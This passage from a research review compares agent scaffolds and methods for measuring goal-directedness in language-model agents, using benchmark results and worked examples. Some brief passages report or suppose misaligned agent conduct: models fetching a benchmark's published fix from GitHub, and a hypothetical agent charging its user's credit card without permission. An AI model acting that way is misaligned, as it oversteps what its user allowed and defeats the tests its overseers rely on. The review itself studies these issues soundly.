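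- Escalation begins with a small, cheap model and switches to a more expensive one after each failed test, ending with GPT-4.

The table gives average accuracy and the total cost for all 164 problems. LDB is an agent that debugs a program by following its execution step by step.

| Method | Correct, % | Cost, US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one answer | 89.6 | 1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0 | 2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2 | 2.45 |
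| Escalation | 85.0 | 0.27 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3 | 6.36 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8 | 3.90 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0 | 134.50 |

None of the complex agents was significantly more accurate than warming. Reflexion cost 59% more than warming and LATS cost 55 times as much, yet both scored slightly lower than GPT-4 did with a single attempt.

The model had also improved. By April 2024, GPT-4 alone scored nearly as high as it had with Reflexion in 2023. Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test with the June 2023 versions of the models, in case the newer ones had seen the problems in training. GPT-4 alone solved 86.5% of the problems, Reflexion 80.2%, LATS 83.5% and warming 90.6%.

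The comparison is not entirely fair to Reflexion and LATS. Retry and warming used the example tests supplied with each problem, whereas the settings that Kapoor and colleagues list for Reflexion and LATS include tests written by the model. Model-written tests are less reliable, as Reflexion's results on MBPP showed, and may explain part of the deficit. Still, a developer who has good tests can get most of the benefit by running them and trying again.

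With GPT-3.5, LATS raised accuracy from 73.9% for a single answer to 80.4%. It cost $9.49 in total, compared with $0.05 for the single answers. GPT-4 without any agent design was more accurate and cost $1.93. Kapoor and colleagues did not run retry or warming with GPT-3.5, so it is unclear how much of the 6.5-point gain came from the search.

"AI Agents That Matter" concluded that it was still an open question whether planning, reflection and debugging help with writing code, and that these techniques might be more useful on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. HumanEval left little room to show an advantage because GPT-4 failed only about 17 of the 164 problems.

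### Search against 250 attempts

Zhou and colleagues had compared LATS with repeated attempts themselves, on HotpotQA. All the methods used GPT-3.5 and had oracle feedback.

| Method | Attempts | Actions proposed per step | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| ReAct, best attempt | 50 | 1 | 38 |
| ReAct, best attempt | 250 | 1 | 42 |
| LATS without branching | 50 | 1 | 48 |
| Complete LATS | 50 | 5 | 63 |

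LATS with fifty attempts and five proposals per step needs roughly as many samples as 250 ReAct attempts, so extra sampling cannot explain the 21-point gap between them. A gap that large on 100 questions is also unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate test, LATS reached 44% with only ten attempts.

The version without branching scored 48%, close to Reflexion's 51% on this benchmark. Branching seems to have added about 15 points, but it also used five times as many proposals. The difference between 42% and 48% is six questions and could be due to chance.

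Successful LATS searches used an average of 173,290 tokens. ReAct used about 9,800 tokens per HotpotQA question in the ReWOO tests, so 250 attempts at that rate would use about 2.4 million. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, and it leaves out failed LATS searches, which probably used more tokens than successful ones.

More attempts helped ReAct little, evidently because it kept failing at the same tasks. It solved 42% of questions with 250 attempts, whereas three independent attempts would have solved 69% if every question had had the same 32% chance of success on each attempt. On WebShop, 30 attempts raised its success rate from 28% to 32%, or two more purchases out of 50.

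This may explain why search helped on HotpotQA but not on HumanEval. A HumanEval attempt is a single short program, which GPT-4 usually gets right, and a fresh sample may avoid an occasional slip. A HotpotQA question needs a chain of searches, and an agent that starts with the wrong page will often do so again if it restarts without notes. LATS adds variety by making the agent propose several next steps. In Wang and colleagues' household test, tree search beat ReAct by 12 points with the same model and budget, which also suggests that search can help by more than adding computation.

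### The same loop with stronger models

METR's measurements show how much agents have improved without a new agent design. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. The January 2026 table in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. METR later corrected a mistake that had inflated recent values by up to 20%, but the increase would still be fourfold if the second figure were a fifth lower. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

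METR took most of these measurements with either a plain ReAct loop, which it used for Opus 4.5, or a scaffold called Triframe. In Triframe, an adviser suggests a strategy before every action, several copies of the model propose actions, other copies rate them, and the program carries out the highest-rated one. Before measuring Opus 4.5, METR mainly used Triframe and a scaffold very similar to ReAct. It chooses the scaffold for each model on a small set of practice tasks, so the figures do not come from one fixed design. But a switch from one old scaffold to another is unlikely to explain a fourfold increase.

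Extra runs cannot explain it either, because METR uses the success rates from all six runs, not just the best one. Within a run, however, an agent can try as many approaches as its token budget allows. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per task, about 46 times what a successful LATS search used on HotpotQA. A strong model in a simple loop may therefore do much of the retrying and comparing that the program around the model did in LATS.

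In February 2026, METR tested whether more elaborate commercial scaffolds would do better than ReAct and Triframe. It compared Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with ReAct for Opus 4.5, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with Triframe for GPT-5. To measure the uncertainty, it repeatedly resampled the results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The second result leans towards Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

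The commercial scaffolds may have been at some disadvantage. Their developers built them mainly for sessions in which a person checks the work, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes offered further help to a user who was not there. METR's set-up also had minor technical problems. The token budget was probably not too small, because quadrupling it for Claude Code barely changed the preliminary result.

Claude Code's to-do lists did not always help Opus 4.5 recover. In one run, the model made a four-step plan and found only at the last step that its solution was poor. It submitted the solution anyway instead of going back to try another approach.

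### A larger effect on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) found much larger differences between scaffolds. Starace tested five models on GAIA, whose questions require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and compared ReAct with two more structured scaffolds. In one, a planner suggests steps, an actor carries them out, and a rater either accepts the answer or sends the work back. In the other, the model writes a plan without using tools and then carries it out with tools. Each model had three attempts at every question, and all the attempts counted.

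The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the harder of the two levels tested. It excludes runs affected by a software error in Anthropic's interface.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 51 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 74 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 78 | 82 |

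Opus gained 28 points from a different scaffold, while GPT-5.5 gained at most 6. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. For the Claude models, this was true on the easier level but not on the harder one. On the easier level, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku and 3 for Opus.

The design probably contributed less than the full 28 points. ReAct used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds and had no text editor, so its scores depend on the tools as well as the loop. Excluding runs that hit an error may also have widened the gap. The error appeared after the software had removed earlier tool calls to shorten the context, which suggests that it mostly affected long runs. If long runs were also harder, excluding them raised the scores of the structured scaffolds but not ReAct's, because ReAct had no such errors.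 Counting those runs as failures reduces Opus's gap to 14 points.

The two structured scaffolds shared the same tools, so they allow a cleaner comparison. Switching between them changed the scores of Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 by at most 4 points. Gemini scored 11 points higher when it planned first, and Haiku scored 26 points lower. The best design therefore depended on the model, at least with reasoning mode off, as it was throughout the study. A separate planning step might help less when a model can reason at length before each action.

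ReAct also recovered less often from failed tool calls. When at least one call failed on the harder level, ReAct reached the right answer 38% of the time on average, compared with 57% for the scaffold with a rater and 51% for planning first. It made 22 tool calls per attempt, while the others made about 9 and 6. The lower recovery rate does not show that ReAct's loop was worse at recovering, because ReAct was less accurate overall and its web tool may have produced different errors.

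### Comparing a new scaffold with a second run

An unchanged agent will solve a somewhat different set of tasks when run again. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used this variation as a baseline for comparison. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and repeated some of the runs without changing anything. The agents had no internet access. In early runs with access, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair from GitHub.

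Repeating a run changed the outcome on a median of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed the outcome on 13%, and changing the model changed it on 26%. The table shows how many of these tasks each model solved, for three of the models, with commas separating repeated runs.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
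| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

The choice between Qwen and Opus matters far more here than the choice of scaffold. Opus did as well in mini-SWE-agent as in Claude Code, even though mini-SWE-agent is close to a bare ReAct loop, with a command line as its only tool. The two scaffolds differed by only 0.2 points on 445 other tasks, averaged over four models.

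With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in solved tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a similar pattern. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, while tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks and measured the sources of variation in success. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between runs. The model's share is small partly because all nine combinations solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks, so it is poor evidence of the gap between a weak model and a strong one. For one model, Inkling,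 the best scaffold was still 7.5 points ahead of the worst.

Dan and colleagues also found that, with the same model and scaffold, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the median successful run. The failing agents had not stopped early, so letting them run longer might not have helped.

These coding comparisons show that a simple loop is now a much stronger baseline than it was in 2023. They don't show whether Reflexion or LATS would help a current model, because the scaffolds are all variations on a loop, and none restarts the task with written notes or searches a tree of saved states.

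### When the scaffold still matters

Scaffolds can still make a large difference when a model runs into a practical limit. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a coding agent a context of 20,480 tokens and eight minutes per attempt. One version of the scaffold kept the full conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With the second version, the agent completely solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43 with the first. The same changes also helped three other models without being adjusted for each one.

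Lewis changed both at once, so the separate effect of interrupting repeated work is unclear. But early ReAct agents needed this kind of help when they kept issuing a useless command. With a larger context and more time, the gain would probably be smaller.

Some differences in agents' scores have little to do with how the agents plan or recover from errors. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably because OpenCode stopped when a response reached the maximum length, whereas Claude Code prompted the model to continue. They also cite a comparison in which one scaffold's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% with a more complete connection to the benchmark, so a researcher who saw only the first score might have blamed the agent's design.

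Training can also make a model dependent on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han describe a study in which models trained on one scaffold's trajectories lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the original models varied far less. Testing such a model in an unfamiliar scaffold may understate its ability, and testing it in its own scaffold may make that design look better than it would be for other models.

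## Whether higher success means more goal-directedness

An agent's success rate depends on its ability and how much of that ability it uses. In the train journey, 60 euros covers the route through junction B but not the one through junction A, although the first ticket to A is cheaper. Suppose one agent could estimate the later fares but buys the cheaper ticket without doing so, while another compares the routes as carefully as it can but gets the fares wrong. Both end up stranded at A and have the same success rate, but only the second used all its ability in trying to reach the city.

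### Comparing results with abilities

Everitt and colleagues separate ability from its use by testing a model on the parts of a task, working out how well it could do on the whole, and comparing this with how well it actually does. In simplified notation, their formula is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\bar{R} - \bar{R}_0}{\bar{R}_c - \bar{R}_0}.$$

$\bar{R}$ is the agent's average score, and $\bar{R}_0$ is the average score of random actions. $\bar{R}_c$ is the best average score a policy with the agent's level of ability $c$ could reach. An agent that makes full use of its ability gets 1, and one that does no better than random actions gets 0.

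Suppose a model has to build the highest tower it can from two of three blocks, which are 10, 8 and 6 centimetres high. The best tower is 18 centimetres, and a random pair averages 16. Separate tests show that the model measures well enough to find the best pair 90% of the time, and that it would otherwise build a 16-centimetre tower. With full use of this ability, its towers would average 17.8 centimetres. If they actually average 17,

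$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{17 - 16}{17.8 - 16} \approx 0.56.$$

A weaker model whose measuring allows an average of only 17 centimetres would score 1 with exactly the same towers.

The real experiments used three to five blocks and four tasks:

- Information gathering: the model builds the highest two-block tower. It can measure blocks as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%.
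- Cognitive effort: the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- Plan and execute: the model also has to build the two towers. At each step there is a 20% chance that a random action replaces its own, and a 20% chance that a distracting passage from Wikipedia appears.
- Combined: the model does all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

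For information gathering, a program started with the errors the model made when it only had to estimate one block's height. The program added errors like these to the true heights, picked the two blocks that then looked tallest, and recorded how tall their tower would be. Repeating this 10,000 times gave the best score possible with the model's measurement errors.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from early 2025 or earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Most of the others clearly fell short, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and built a poor tower anyway. In another, it measured the two most promising of four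 blocks four times each, which halves the typical error, and built the best possible tower.

Goal-directedness scores also differed from task success. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness on it. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost without error, but they did no better than the other models when they had to plan the towers first, so their goal-directedness was lower.

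The models came out in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Prompts had some effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Everitt and colleagues say the encouraged model was still far from its potential, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that the same model's shortfall on information gathering could be due to chance.

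A low score could also mean that a model is bad at combining skills it has separately. Everitt and colleagues read the records and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although on three of the tasks all of them needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Long contexts don't seem to be the main cause either, since Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the subtasks one by one in a single context than they did on the whole task. Training may also have taught the models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times.

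ToolMaze found a similar gap in newer models. A few sentences warning about faulty tools roughly doubled Claude's success, which suggests that Claude had ability it wasn't using, although nobody tested the necessary skills separately.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

Another approach needs no separate tests of ability. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on this idea.

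In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. To test whether it pursues the cheese, they consider every possible rate of success. For each rate, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as not to assume anything else about the mouse. They then pick whichever of these behaviours best predicts the real mouse and compare it with a prediction that treats every action as equally likely:

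$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, $U$ is the supposed goal and $\Pi_U$ is the set of most-random behaviours. The sum runs over the decisions $D$, each of which has $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ options and depends on the information $\mathrm{Pa}_D$.

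A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because you can predict its movements from the cheese just as well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that making the score negative for worse-than-random results would fix this.

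The score of 0.19 doesn't show why the mouse misses a fifth of the cheese. Suppose one mouse always follows its nose, which is right 80% of the time, while another smells perfectly but wanders off 20% of the time. The formula of Everitt and colleagues would give the first mouse 1 and the second 0.6. MEG can also separate them, but only if the researcher includes the smell in the model as the information the mouse acts on. The first mouse then scores 0.69 because it always follows the smell, while the second still scores 0.19.

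MEG also shows why success on an easy task is weak evidence of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues measured agents that acted perfectly in a small grid world, enlarging the goal from one square to four. The agents' score for pursuing the goal fell as the goal grew, because more ways of behaving would have reached it.

Comparing agent designs would require care because the maximum score rises with the number of decisions. An agent that makes one two-way choice can score at most 0.69, while one that makes twenty such choices can score up to 13.9. An agent that runs a long loop could therefore outscore one that makes a single tool call just because it provides more evidence.

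### Looking inside the model

Both measures rely on a system's outward behaviour, so an agent that acts sensibly on a false belief may seem less goal-directed than it is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to read the agent's beliefs as well in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, move through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares to a goal, and gave it the whole grid as text before each move.

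They first changed the grids in ways that should not matter to an agent pursuing the goal, such as rotating them or swapping the start and the goal. This made no detectable difference. The model was also good at intermediate goals. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every attempt.

Arghal and colleagues next removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still succeeded 98.9% of the time, but the key distracted it in a way the success rate alone doesn't show. It picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress because it was trained on so much text about games.

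A probe was trained to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid by predicting each square's contents from the model's internal activity. It was right for roughly 70% of squares and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the probe's map. Many apparent lapses may therefore have been reasonable moves based on an inaccurate map.

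The evidence is suggestive at best. With only four possible directions, some wrong moves will fit a distorted map by chance. The model's moves were also optimal more often on the real grid (about 87% of the time) than on the decoded one (82.5%). Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the decoding, which reduces a blurred position to a single square. When they altered the model's internal activity directly, its moves changed only if they altered all the layers at once. So the information is present, but it is less clear that the model uses it in the form the probe decodes.

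### Does the answer depend on the observer?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It would make the same run in all three cases, but if somebody replaced the cheese with bread, only the mouse that wanted to end its hunger would still have a reason to run.

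The same problem could reverse a ranking of agent designs. Suppose one agent reaches the city by charging a ticket to its user's credit card without permission, and another stops at A and reports that it has run out of money. The first agent is more goal-directed if the goal is to arrive, but the second is if the goal is to arrive within a 60-euro budget or else report back. The agents' behaviour doesn't determine which description of the goal to use.

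*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from the goal to the agent. Judging whether a system pursues a goal requires first deciding where the system ends and its environment begins, which changes in behaviour count as adapting, and what separates a real goal from a trivial one. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of 20 degrees. On this view, each of these choices is arbitrary, and together they determine whether the system counts as pursuing a goal.

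Examining a system's internals still requires these choices. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that different networks can realise the same goal in different ways, and that a mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is weak evidence against the probes of Arghal and colleagues, because those use the activity of a single network while it works.

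Some theories of life set a stricter standard for goal-directedness. *A Matter of Time* (2026) ties it to the way an organism maintains the conditions of its own existence, and holds that a target assigned by a designer is not enough. None of the four agent designs would meet this standard, but an agent that works around every restriction would be just as concerning either way.

One reply to the objection is that a measurement can depend on a frame and still be objective within it, as speed does. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's position, holds that there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is an agent, but there is an objective fact about how well a given observer can predict it by ascribing beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of a system's behaviour, one as an agent that optimises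 something and one as a device that maps inputs to outputs. The device explanation "It always outputs 20" predicts the broken thermostat perfectly, so ascribing a goal to it doesn't improve the prediction.

Experiments can also rule out some of the rival descriptions. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If we tell an agent that the onward fares from A and B have swapped, it should now go through A if it is trying to reach the city, but not if it has merely learned to prefer B. Abel and colleagues answer that the outcome of such a test still depends on which variables the researcher includes. That is true, but researchers who include the same variables can check each other's results.

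These replies justify comparing two designs on the same task if researchers state the goal and the agent's boundary in advance. They don't yield a single score for how goal-directed an agent is in general. They also don't guarantee that a goal that predicts an agent's behaviour today will predict it in a new situation, as a commenter on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* objected. That matters because safety researchers worry most about situations nobody has observed yet. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures can be useful if researchers make the assumptions explicit.

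### Model or scaffold?

No study appears to have scored ReAct, Reflexion and tree search on either measure. Everitt and colleagues tested models without extra scaffolding and left tree search to future work. But their models reasoned, acted and received the result at every step, so the set-up was already close to a ReAct loop. Any account of how the measures apply to Reflexion and tree search therefore relies on analysis.

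A scaffold can raise success by adding ability or by getting the model to use more of what it has. Suppose random actions never complete a task, and a model in a ReAct loop succeeds 30% of the time but could succeed 60% of the time if it fully used its ability. Its goal-directedness is 30/60, or 0.5. With tree search, it succeeds 54% of the time. If the search only gets the model to use more of its existing ability, the maximum success rate is still 60% and goal-directedness rises to 0.9. If the search also adds ability, by letting the agent return to earlier states and undo mistakes, the maximum might rise to 90%, and goal-directedness would then be 0.6.

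The loop mainly adds ability. Without it, an agent could not use its first readings to decide which block to measure again, however committed it was to its goal. Whether an agent with the loop does so depends on the model.

Memory can help a Reflexion agent succeed by giving it new information or by getting it to use abilities it already had. A note that records where the lamp is gives the next attempt information it would otherwise lack, while a note to try the second booking tool prompts the agent to do something it could have done anyway. Both kinds of note work only if the scaffold loads them into the context. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the same point about the stored parts of an agent's identity.

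Tree search gives the agent a new ability, restoring an earlier state, but it also compares five possible actions, which the model could have listed and compared by itself. Models often don't make such comparisons, as when they ignored an exact simulator that researchers had given them. In tree search, the program makes the comparison whether or not the model would have.

This raises the question of what is pursuing the goal. In the falling-tower test of Everitt and colleagues, the model decides whether to rebuild. In Reflexion, the program decides whether to retry, so even a model that always gives up becomes part of a persistent agent. In an extreme case, a model could pick ticket A or B at random while the program resets the journey after each failure and stops on arrival. The agent will almost certainly reach the city eventually, but the MEG of its ticket choices is zero because they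 are random. If we also count the program's decisions to restart or stop, the MEG is positive, and all the goal-directedness comes from the program.

The philosophical paper *AI Wellbeing* (2025) supports drawing the boundary around the whole agent. It describes language agents that keep their beliefs, desires and plans in files, and argues that the program gives these their roles by determining how the model processes them. By contrast, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) looks for goal pursuit in the trained model, examining whether the model forms the right subgoals, keeps track of the situation, holds on to the main goal when it meets an obstacle and checks its work. Both can be right about different agents. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), seven of 13 coding agents use a ReAct loop as their main control structure, and such a loop leaves most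 of these decisions to the model.

Tree search differs in that the scorer influences where the agent goes. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts a separate judge model as part of the environment because the agent cannot modify it. By that definition, a search that uses a separate model as its scorer is partly directed from outside the agent.

Researchers could find out how much the scorer directs the agent by giving the scorer and the model that proposes actions different goals. In the train journey, the model's goal might be to reach the city, while the scorer rates each state by the money left. After the first ticket, the agent has 50 euros left at A and 30 at B. The scorer is directing the agent if it chooses A, but the model's proposals matter more if it goes through B anyway. The result would probably vary by task, because a scorer can only choose among the actions that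 the model proposes.
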